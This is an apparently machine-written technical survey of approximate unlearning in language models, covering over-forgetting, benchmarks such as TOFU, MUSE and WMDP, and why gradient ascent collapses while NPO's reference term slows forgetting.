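# Over-forgetting and reference terms in approximate unlearning for language models

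## What is approximate unlearning, and when has a model forgotten too much?

Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Interest in doing this with large language models comes mainly from privacy law (the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten"), copyright disputes, and the fear that a model could help someone build a weapon. A database operator can meet a deletion request by deleting a row, but a language model doesn't store its training data in separate records. As Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues point out in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), what the model learned from one document is spread across billions of weights that also hold everything else it learned.

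The safe way to remove unwanted data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, but hardly anyone can afford to do this for each request. Approximate unlearning fine-tunes the finished model for a short while and aims to produce roughly the model that retraining would have. It often overshoots. The model becomes worse at the unwanted material than a model never trained on it, or it loses knowledge that nobody asked to remove, and in bad cases it stops producing sensible text.

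### The yardstick: a model that never saw the data

The training set $D$ has two parts. The *forget set* $D_f$ contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* $D_r$ contains the rest. The *initial model* is trained on all of $D$, before any unlearning. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch on $D_r$ only.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper which argues that researchers overuse the word "unlearning", give the formal definitions. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Unlearning is *exact* if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as the models that retraining on $D_r$ produces. It is *approximate* if the two distributions lie within some tolerance $\tau$ of each other:

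$$\text{Dist}(\text{unlearned},\ \text{retrained}) \le \tau$$

The distance may compare weights or behaviour, such as answers to a set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues leave that choice open and require only that the baseline be a model retrained without the forget set.

A lower score on the forget set is not always better. A model that never saw the data can still get part of an answer right by guessing, or by using general knowledge or the wording of the question. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on invented authors, measured how much of the recorded answers Llama-2-7B reproduced, using ROUGE, a score for word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.36 before it had seen any facts about these authors, presumably because the answers repeat names and phrases from the questions. After fine-tuning on those facts, it scored 0.98. An unlearned model that scored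 zero would therefore behave very differently from a model that had never been trained on them.

The same reasoning applies to abilities. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer that must unlearn mathematical reasoning examples it had no right to use. Afterwards, it is acceptable for the model to still solve hard problems only if the retrained model could solve them too.

In language model benchmarks, retraining "from scratch" means repeating only the fine-tuning, not the pretraining. Researchers take a pretrained model that was not trained on the material, then fine-tune one copy on the whole dataset to get the initial model and another on the retain set alone to get the retrained model. This works when the model acquired the knowledge through fine-tuning. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, there is usually no retrained model to compare with.

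### What the training minimizes

Maren Tolvik is an invented novelist. The forget set contains the question "What genre does Maren Tolvik write in?" and the recorded answer "historical fiction".

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so the losses use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

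$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer's tokens before position $t$. Suppose the initial model gives "historical" a probability of 0.90 and then gives "fiction" 0.80. The whole answer has probability 0.72 and log-probability −0.11 − 0.22 = −0.33 (natural logarithms throughout). An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.90, has a total probability of only 0.35, even though its average token probability is higher. Some methods and metrics correct for length by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens.

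To compare two models it helps to look at all the possible answers at once. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this for two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions agree and grows as $q$ gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under $p$. For example, suppose a model can choose among only three opening tokens, "historical", "romance" and "crime". The retrained model, whose training data never mentioned Tolvik, gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. The initial model gives them 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. With the retrained model as $p$ and the initial model as $q$, the three terms are −0.30, 1.06 and 0.60, and the divergence is 1.36. The divergence depends on the order of the models, and swapping them gives 1.15.

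Most of the methods in this field minimize an objective of one shape, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write as

$$\min_\theta\ \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\,\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\,\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over examples. The *forget loss* $\ell_f$ removes the forget set, the *retain loss* $\ell_r$ preserves the rest, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight on the retain loss. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, but some methods instead use a KL divergence from the initial model on retain prompts. Most of the innovation is in the forget loss. The simplest forget loss is $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and minimizing it makes the recorded answer less and less likely. This method is called gradient ascent, and negative preference optimization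 (NPO) is a bounded variant of it.

The formula doesn't include the retrained model, and can't, because approximate unlearning is meant to avoid training one. The objective pushes the model to forget the forget set and keep the retain set, but neither term sets the level at which forgetting should stop. In *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) show that when a model was trained on TOFU with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, its prediction loss on the forget examples kept rising and eventually passed that of the retrained model. They argue that stopping at a fixed threshold helps little because the right stopping point varies with the model, the data and even the individual example.

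### Two meanings of "reference"

Many forget losses compare the model in training with a second, frozen model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this second model the reference model in *Negative Preference Optimization*, which introduced NPO, and their loss uses the initial model for it. Maini and colleagues use the same term for the model trained only on the retain set. So "close to the reference model" can describe a model that has forgotten nothing or one that has forgotten perfectly, depending on the paper.

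From here on, *reference model* means the model a loss uses for comparison, which in most objectives is a frozen copy of the initial model. *Retrained model* means the model used to judge whether unlearning succeeded. The distinction matters because a loss can measure the current model's distance from the initial model at every step, but success is defined by its distance from the retrained model, which nobody has.

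### Three ways to forget too much

A model has over-forgotten if it has lost more knowledge than the retrained model lacks, whether from the forget set or elsewhere. It has under-forgotten if it retains more of the forget set's influence than the retrained model does. Here is the Tolvik question again, with invented numbers for each outcome.

| Model | "historical" | "romance" | "crime" | KL from the retrained model |
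|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Under-forgotten | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Retrained | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Over-forgotten | 0.001 | 0.624 | 0.375 | 0.88 |
| Over-forgotten, after more training | 0.000001 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 2.26 |

The under-forgotten model still gives the recorded answer more than half the time. The retrained model mostly guesses romance and guesses historical fiction one time in five. The over-forgotten model also mostly guesses romance, so comparing only the most likely answers shows no difference between it and the retrained model. But it assigns almost no probability to historical fiction, which is an ordinary guess for a novelist. With further training, the model ends up farther from the retrained model than it was before unlearning began.

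This *suppression below the retrained level* has a cost that no choice among the other answers can repair. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, prove a lower bound. Suppose the retrained model gives some set of answers a total probability $\rho$, and unlearning forces that total down to $\alpha$ or less, with $\alpha$ below $\rho$. Then, however the model shares out the remaining probability, its KL divergence from the retrained model is at least

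$$\rho\log\frac{\rho}{\alpha}+(1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\alpha}$$

For $\rho = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.001$ this gives 0.88, as in the table, and the value grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Suppression also leaves a trace. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *MUSE*, a benchmark of news articles and books, that an abnormally high loss on a text reveals that the text was once in the training data, just as an abnormally low loss does. This defeats the purpose of a deletion request made on privacy grounds.

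*Collateral forgetting* is the loss of knowledge outside the forget set, and it tends to be worst for knowledge closely related to that set. When Maini and colleagues unlearned 5 per cent of their invented authors from Llama-2-7B with gradient ascent plus a retain loss, answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors declined less, and answers about general world facts hardly changed. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found the same pattern with real history. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster, then asked it questions about the space shuttle Challenger that were unconnected with the accident. Under the same kind of training, the share of these questions it could answer fell from 44 per cent to zero, while the share for general knowledge fell from 86 to 64 per cent. Unlearning also affected a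 question about the spelling of the shuttle's name. Asked which letter is the first to occur a second time in "Challenger", the initial model correctly said L, but a model unlearned with NPO said C.

The most extreme case is *degeneration*, where the output stops being a usable answer. The model may produce gibberish. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model trained with gradient ascent and a retain loss for the name of an invented geology author, it answered "narr narr narr" and so on. The model may also refuse questions indiscriminately. A method can train it to say "I don't know" to the forget questions, and the refusals spread to the retain questions because they look much the same. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes this as excessive ignorance and reports that scores on the retain set fell almost in step with scores on the forget set, because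 the model answered most questions with a refusal template.

Researchers disagree about whether a model that refuses only the forget questions has already forgotten too much. By the strict definition, which Cong and colleagues hold to, it has, unless the retrained model would refuse too. Peleg and colleagues want refusals because, with plain suppression, nobody controls what the model says in place of the suppressed answer, and when the forgotten facts concern a real person, it can invent something harmful. They have a point about deployed products. But a polite refusal about Tolvik is a trained habit that the retrained model lacks, so it is evidence of good behaviour rather than of removed influence. The retrained model therefore remains the cleaner standard for measuring over-forgetting.

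Papers define excessive forgetting differently. Lee and colleagues use "over-unlearning" for an abnormally high loss on the forget set, Fan and colleagues use "over-forgetting" for a serious loss of general usefulness, and Peleg and colleagues use it for damage to knowledge outside the target. A method can fix one of these problems without changing the others, so a claim to have reduced over-forgetting means little unless the reader knows which kind was measured.

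### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three 2024 benchmarks: TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. In *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning tests, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) chose them as the most cited and most used. *K-Bench* (2026) still describes them as dominant, and *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports experiments on all three.

TOFU contains 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the biographies from randomly assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' occupations, so that no pretrained model could already know the facts. The task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data. Papers often call these settings forget01, forget05 and forget10. The retain set is the other authors.

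TOFU's central measurement is the *truth ratio*. Each question has a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style (e.g. "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction"). The truth ratio is the average probability the model gives the wrong answers divided by the probability it gives the paraphrased right answer, with each probability corrected for length. If a model gives the right answer 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.2 on average, the ratio is 0.33, which suggests that it knows the answer. A model that doesn't know the answer should score around 1. A model trained to avoid the truth can score far higher. For example, if it gives the right answer 0.01 and the wrong ones 0.10 on average, the ratio is 10.

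*Forget quality* is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares these truth ratios, one per forget question, with those of the retrained model. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A p-value below the customary 0.05 means that the test found a difference between the two models, while a high value means that it found none. For the initial model on the 10 per cent task, the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Because the test detects gaps in either direction, over-forgetting can lower forget quality just as under-forgetting can.

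*Model utility* measures how well the model retains what it was not meant to forget. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores, which come from applying three measures (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio) to three sets of questions (on the retained authors, real authors and world facts). A single low score lowers a harmonic mean much more than an ordinary average. If eight scores are 0.8 and one is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 and the harmonic mean is 0.30.

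MUSE uses real text at a larger scale. In its News setting, the forget and retain sets are separate collections of BBC articles from after August 2023, with 0.8 million tokens to forget. In its Books setting, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set comes from a fan encyclopedia about them. *VerbMem* measures verbatim memorization by giving the model the opening of a forget text and using ROUGE to score its continuation against the original. *KnowMem* scores the model's answers to questions about the content in the same way. On the retain set, KnowMem measures preserved utility.

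*PrivLeak* measures whether an outsider could detect that the forget set was once in the training data. The test behind it examines how improbable the model finds a text's least likely tokens, and tries to separate forget texts from comparable held-out texts that no model was trained on. An AUC score summarizes the result. As MUSE orients it, the AUC is close to 0 when forget texts look much more familiar to the model than held-out ones, about 0.5 when the two look alike, and close to 1 when forget texts look much stranger. PrivLeak is the relative difference from the retrained model, usually in per cent:

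$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

A score of zero is ideal, a large negative score indicates under-forgetting, and a large positive score indicates over-forgetting. If the unlearned model has an AUC of 0.9 and the retrained model has an AUC of 0.5, the score is +80 per cent. The initial model scores −99.8 on News.

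The MUSE results also show that the same model can forget too much on one measure and too little on another. On the News forget set, the retrained model scores 20.8 out of 100 on VerbMem and 33.1 on KnowMem. NPO with a retain loss lowered VerbMem to 1.2, far below the retrained level, but left KnowMem at 54.6, far above it. The model could barely continue the articles but could still answer questions about them. Its PrivLeak was +105.8. Lee and colleagues mark lower VerbMem and KnowMem as better, with the retrained model's score as the level to reach, so scoring far below that level carries no penalty on either measure.

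*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public test for measuring hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry and for comparing methods of removing it. The test uses multiple-choice questions with four options, 4,157 in the first release and 3,668 in the published version. The questions cover knowledge that borders on the dangerous material or leads up to it, so that the test does not itself become a manual. A good method lowers accuracy on these questions towards the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, while maintaining scores on general tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects.

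The model learned the knowledge that WMDP targets from unknown sources in its general training data, and the papers and code passages in the forget set are only a stand-in for those sources. There is no retrained model to compare against. Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures suppression of a capability, not unlearning in the strict sense. WMDP can detect degeneration and collateral forgetting, such as the loss of ordinary biology along with virology, but it can't show whether a model has fallen below the level of one that never saw the data.

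## Why does gradient ascent collapse, and what does NPO's reference term change?

Gradient ascent increases the model's loss on the forget set to try to remove only what the model learned from that data. It needs only the forget set and a few lines of code. Zhang and colleagues found that, used alone, it soon wrecks the model, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. Their remedy, NPO, slows the collapse a great deal but doesn't specify when forgetting should stop.

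### A loss with no floor

Gradient ascent minimizes the log-probability of the recorded answer, $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A probability of 0.01 gives a loss of −4.6, $10^{-6}$ gives −13.8, and $10^{-100}$ gives −230. Because the loss has no lower bound, the optimizer can keep reducing it by making the answer less likely, long after this makes any noticeable difference to what the model writes.

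That would do little harm if the slope of the loss flattened out as the answer disappeared. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that it doesn't. Take a linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta_l$ for each class. For an input $x$ it computes a score, or *logit*, $z_l=\theta_l\cdot x$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_l=\frac{e^{z_l}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

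If $l$ is the class to forget, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's weights is

$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\log p_l=(1-p_l)\,x$$

Once the classifier has forgotten the class, $p_l$ is near zero and the gradient is almost $x$. So each further step moves the weights by about the same amount, no matter how much the classifier has already forgotten.

A language model picks each token through the same softmax, so the factor $1-p$ applies to the logit of every recorded token. In the Tolvik example, the initial model gives "historical" a probability of 0.90, so the factor is 0.10. The retrained model gives it 0.20, so the factor is 0.80. Gradient ascent therefore pushes on that logit eight times as strongly when forgetting should end as it did at the start, and the factor keeps rising towards 1 if the probability falls further. Ordinary training has the same gradient with the opposite sign,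 but it drives the probability towards 1, where the gradient vanishes.

Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stable Forgetting* that under gradient ascent, the logits of a multilayer network grow without limit as the loss does. If the signals entering the last layer stay bounded, that layer's weights must also grow without limit. If the signals don't stay bounded, the layer's gradients become arbitrarily large at some steps. The instability can then spread back to earlier layers. Because a language model uses the same layers for every other prompt, the damage isn't confined to the forget set.

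When *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) ran plain gradient ascent on TOFU, the loss on retain data exploded within tens of steps and model utility fell to 0.000. The paper leaves gradient ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". Several later proposals start by bounding the loss from below. The forget loss in *BLADE* (2026), for instance, stays between 0 and $\tau\log V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ is a setting between 0 and 1.

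### Why not just stop early?

It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent, although the model may pass close to the retrained model before it collapses. On the smallest TOFU task, Zhang and colleagues saw forget quality peak at the sixth gradient step and then fall drastically. They also found no pattern in the best stopping time.

In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on image classifiers, which need little enough compute to be retrained many times. They tried many learning rates and training lengths, and judged each setting by comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. With a forget set of only ten random images, some runs did end up near the retrained models, but finding them required knowing the right learning rate and when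 to stop. In their view, picking the best run after seeing the scores gives a false sense of success.

They also object to the goal itself. Suppose the forget set is a random sample of the training data. The retrained model has never seen these examples, so its accuracy on them should match its accuracy on other new examples. They bound the chance that the two accuracies differ by $\epsilon$ or more at $2\exp(-2|D_f|\epsilon^2)$. For 1,000 forget examples and a gap of five percentage points, the bound is about 1.3 per cent. Pushing accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. Deletion requests are rarely random samples, though, so the bound doesn't directly apply to a request to forget an author or a book.

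### What a retain loss adds

*Gradient difference*, or GradDiff, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In the TOFU baselines, Maini and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ and drew one random retain example for each forget example, so that the amount of computation would depend only on the size of the forget set. Methods that used retain data did better than plain gradient ascent, but their models still began to produce gibberish after just two epochs (passes through the forget set).

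The retain loss can't fall below zero, but the ascent term has no lower bound, so their sum has none either. The retain loss does oppose the ascent term, and according to *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, GradDiff settles at a point where the two forces balance. This is better than diverging, but the balance depends on $\lambda$ and on how much the two datasets overlap, and nothing makes it match the retrained model. Garg and colleagues also measured excessive weight growth under GradDiff, which they attribute to the ascent term.

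The resulting model can answer one question normally and the next with nonsense. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes answers from a GradDiff model that had unlearned 10 per cent of TOFU. The model correctly named a retained author's latest book, but when asked which award a forgotten author had won, it answered "Sorry" and then repeated "Christmas" over and over.

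In some cases, training on the combined loss moves the model away from the retrained model from the first step. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show this for a simplified logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, in which a feature's weight rises with the share of examples that have the feature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 per cent of 900 retain examples and 20 per cent of 100 forget examples have a feature. The share in the full dataset is 47 per cent. Deleting the forget set raises it to 50 per cent, so the retrained model has a slightly larger weight than the initial one. Descent on the retain set combined with ascent on the forget set acts as if the share were 50 minus 20, or 30 per cent, and shrinks the weight. No stopping time helps, because the initial model is closer to the retrained model than any later model is. Language models are very different from this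 simplified example, and nobody has shown how often the same thing happens in them.

### Training the model to refuse

A developer can train the model to give a replacement answer instead of only making the original less likely. For "I don't know" (IDK) training, Maini and colleagues replaced the recorded answers in the forget set with refusals, drawn from 100 wordings, and trained the model on them in the ordinary way alongside the retain set. The IDK loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks once the model refuses reliably.

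The refusals spread to ordinary questions, and *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* explains why a retain loss doesn't prevent this. The usual retain loss protects the probability of the recorded answer but has no term that penalizes refusals. In the paper's tests, refusal training barely changed the probability of the original answers, even while the model's output turned into refusals.

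Those two findings can both be true because an unlikely first token is enough to keep the model from giving an answer. Suppose each of an answer's ten tokens has a probability of 0.95, given the ones before it, and refusal training lowers only the first token's probability to 0.05. The average token probability is still 0.86, but the model now almost never starts the answer.

A more elaborate version uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised to train chatbots on human comparisons. Each training example has a preferred answer $y_w$ ("win") and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("lose"). For unlearning, the refusal is the preferred answer and the recorded answer is the rejected one.

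The reference model also comes from DPO. Qin and colleagues retrace the derivation, which starts from an older way of training chatbots that maximizes a reward $R(x,y)$ for good answers, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The constant $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for this objective has a known form,

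$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

DPO then assumes that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(R_w-R_l)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains only the two models, and training maximizes the probability of the recorded preferences. In the scaling that Zhang and colleagues use, the loss is

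$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Chatbot training keeps the model close to a reference model because the reference is competent, but in unlearning the reference model still has the data to be forgotten.

DPO with refusals causes at least as much over-forgetting as plain IDK training. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, used 20 others in the retain loss, and held back 20 more for testing. On the held-back people, model utility fell from 0.61 to 0.0000 under both IDK and DPO, each with a retain loss. Scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU hardly moved (0.64 before, 0.62 after). On TriviaQA, whose short questions look much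 like those in the forget set, DPO cut the score from 0.51 to 0.09. The drop came more from the model learning to refuse anything that looked like a short factual question than from it losing general knowledge.

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, found the same on TOFU, where the initial model's utility is about 76 out of 100. DPO with a retain loss still scored 75.7 after unlearning 1 per cent of the authors, but zero at 5 and 10 per cent. IDK training scored 66.9, zero and 5.3 at the same three levels. A zero means that at least one component of the score collapsed, so the model may still be useful in some respects.

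Penalizing the refusal directly on retain questions helps. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* proposes a retain term, answer preservation, that grows stronger as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the right answer. With it, utility on the held-back people was 0.53 instead of zero, and Zare Zade and colleagues measured 75.2 and 74.2 on the two larger TOFU tasks. But a model that refuses only when it should may still have the knowledge it was trained to forget. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested IDK training with answer preservation on WMDP's biology questions. The model often refused to answer open-ended questions but still picked many correct answers when the questions were multiple-choice.

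### Dropping the preferred answer

A forget set says what the model should not answer and nothing about what it should answer instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept DPO's rejected answer and deleted the preferred one. Write $r$ for the recorded answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model:

$$r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The NPO loss is then

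$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

This is only loosely a derivation. DPO's formula follows from a model of how people choose between two answers, and $Z(x)$ cancels only because there are two. NPO uses only one answer, so there is no choice to model, and NPO has to be justified by how it behaves in training.

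Its behaviour is easiest to see in the gradient. The reference model is frozen, so only $\pi_\theta$ changes, and differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}$$

This is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a gradient weight $W$. At the start of unlearning the current model is identical to the reference model, so $r=1$ and $W=1$, and the first step is exactly a step of gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, $W$ shrinks. With $\beta=0.1$ it shrinks like this:

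| $\log r$ | Recorded answer's probability, compared with the initial model | Weight $W$ | NPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1 | 13.9 |
| −10 | about 22,000 times lower | 0.54 | 6.3 |
| −50 | about $5\times10^{21}$ times lower | 0.013 | 0.13 |

The weight falls slowly. An answer that has become 22,000 times less likely still receives more than half the weight it would under gradient ascent. The drop in the bottom row would be extreme for a single token, but $\log r$ adds up over the whole answer, so a 50-token answer reaches that value once each token's probability has fallen to 37 per cent of what it was.

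A larger $\beta$ brakes sooner. With $\beta=1$, the weight at $\log r=-10$ is already below 0.0001. In the other direction, as $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any fixed $r$, so $W$ approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. The loss shows the same thing. For small $\beta$, $r^\beta\approx 1+\beta\log r$, and therefore

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta)\ \approx\ \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log r$$

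The first term on the right is a constant. The second is the gradient-ascent loss, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, minus the reference model's log-probability, which doesn't change during training.

### The brake sets no stopping point

NPO's loss is bounded below by zero. Because $\log(1+r^\beta)$ falls whenever $r$ falls, the loss approaches zero only as $r$ does, which means the model's probability of giving the recorded answer also goes to zero. The formula doesn't include the retrained model's probability, so fully minimizing the loss over-forgets any answer that a model trained without the data might sometimes guess.

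If we treat "historical" as the whole answer in the Tolvik example, with $\beta=0.1$ and the initial model as the reference, the push on the token's logit is $1-p$ under gradient ascent and $W(1-p)$ under NPO.

| Model | Probability of "historical" | Gradient ascent's push | $W$ | NPO's push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Under-forgotten | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
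| Retrained | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Over-forgotten | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Over-forgotten, after more training | 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Forgetting should stop when the probability of the forgotten text falls to the level a retrained model would give it. At that level, NPO still pushes the probability down 92 per cent as strongly as gradient ascent does. Its push is strongest near a probability of 0.05, well below the retrained level, and weakens only as the probability falls further.

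Raising $\beta$ doesn't solve this. With $\beta=10$, halving the probability cuts $W$ to 0.002, which for a given learning rate is close to a stop. But the stop then comes just below the *initial* model's probability, wherever the retrained model's may be. Suppose the initial model gives two answers a probability of 0.90 each, and the retrained model would give one of them 0.20 and the other 0.0001. NPO applies the same brake to both. (SimNPO's authors object to a related effect of measuring everything from the initial model, which they call reference-model bias.)

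The reference term therefore controls the speed of forgetting. This helps because slower forgetting leaves a wider window in which stopping training gives a decent model. When to stop still depends on the training schedule, the retain loss and the developer.

### How much slower

Zhang and colleagues prove how large the difference in speed is for logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and one weight per input feature. The theorem covers the forget loss alone, without a retain loss, and makes these assumptions:

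- there are at most as many forget examples as input features, and the examples are linearly independent;
- the examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is at most a small constant divided by $n_f$, the number of forget examples;
- the examples' lengths lie between fixed positive bounds, and the initial weights are bounded too;
- for NPO, the step size $\eta$ is at most 1.

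They measure the distance from the initial model by how far its scores on the forget examples have moved. After $t$ steps this distance is

$$\text{gradient ascent: about } \frac{\eta\,t}{\sqrt{n_f}}\qquad\qquad \text{NPO: about } \sqrt{n_f}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{c\,\eta\,t}{n_f}\right)$$

where "about" means that the true distance lies between two constant multiples of the first expression, and between two versions of the second with different constants. Gradient ascent moves away linearly and NPO logarithmically.

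The idea behind the proof is simple. Because the examples are nearly orthogonal, forgetting one hardly affects the others, and each can be followed separately. Let $s$ be how far one example's score has dropped. Under gradient ascent $s$ grows by a roughly constant amount per step. Under NPO the weight shrinks roughly like $e^{-\beta s}$, so $s$ grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-\beta s}$, and the solution of that equation is

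$$s(t)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+\beta c\,t)$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $c=1$, the drop after 1,000 steps is 46 under NPO and 1,000 under gradient ascent. After 10,000 steps, the drops are 69 and 10,000.

NPO diverges too, because logarithmic growth has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that some divergence is unavoidable when the goal is to reverse an optimization. Their theorem describes how fast the model moves away from its starting point, not how close it gets to the retrained model. The near-orthogonality assumption also removes most of the interaction between examples. In a language model, that interaction causes much of the collateral forgetting.

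### The original experiments

Zhang and colleagues first tested NPO on a synthetic classifier. They generated 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples with yes-or-no labels, made "yes" more common in the forget set, and ran each method for 2,000 steps. Because the classifier was small enough to retrain, they could directly measure the KL divergence from the retrained model on each set.

When the inputs of the forget and retain sets came from different regions, every method except the equivalent of IDK training (coin-flip labels with a retain loss) got within 0.005 of the retrained model on the forget set in the first 1,200 steps. On the retain set, gradient ascent then kept drifting away from the retrained model, with or without a retain loss. NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and levelled off. So did DPO with coin-flip labels as the preferred answers, which suggests that DPO's trouble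 in language models comes more from the refusals than from having a preferred answer. The learning rate and $\beta$ were tuned for each method, and NPO used $\beta=1$, or $\beta=10$ when the two sets had the same distribution of inputs.

The TOFU experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, trained for ten epochs, with results averaged over five random seeds. When the forget set was 5 per cent of the data, only methods based on NPO reached a forget quality above 0.05. At 10 per cent, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. These comparisons take each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest, and finding that epoch requires the retrained model, so the training curves are better evidence for NPO's practical value. Under gradient ascent, forget quality rose briefly and then fell to a very small value, whereas under NPO it reached a plateau after several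 epochs and stayed there.

The reference term doesn't fully explain that plateau. On the 10 per cent task, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 steadily increased utility. Forget quality also rose up to a weight of 2, but then fell. The NPO paper conjectures that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model gives fluent answers with the wrong names, as the retrained model does. If that is right, the retain loss is a large part of what keeps NPO near the retrained model, and the developer has to find its best weight.

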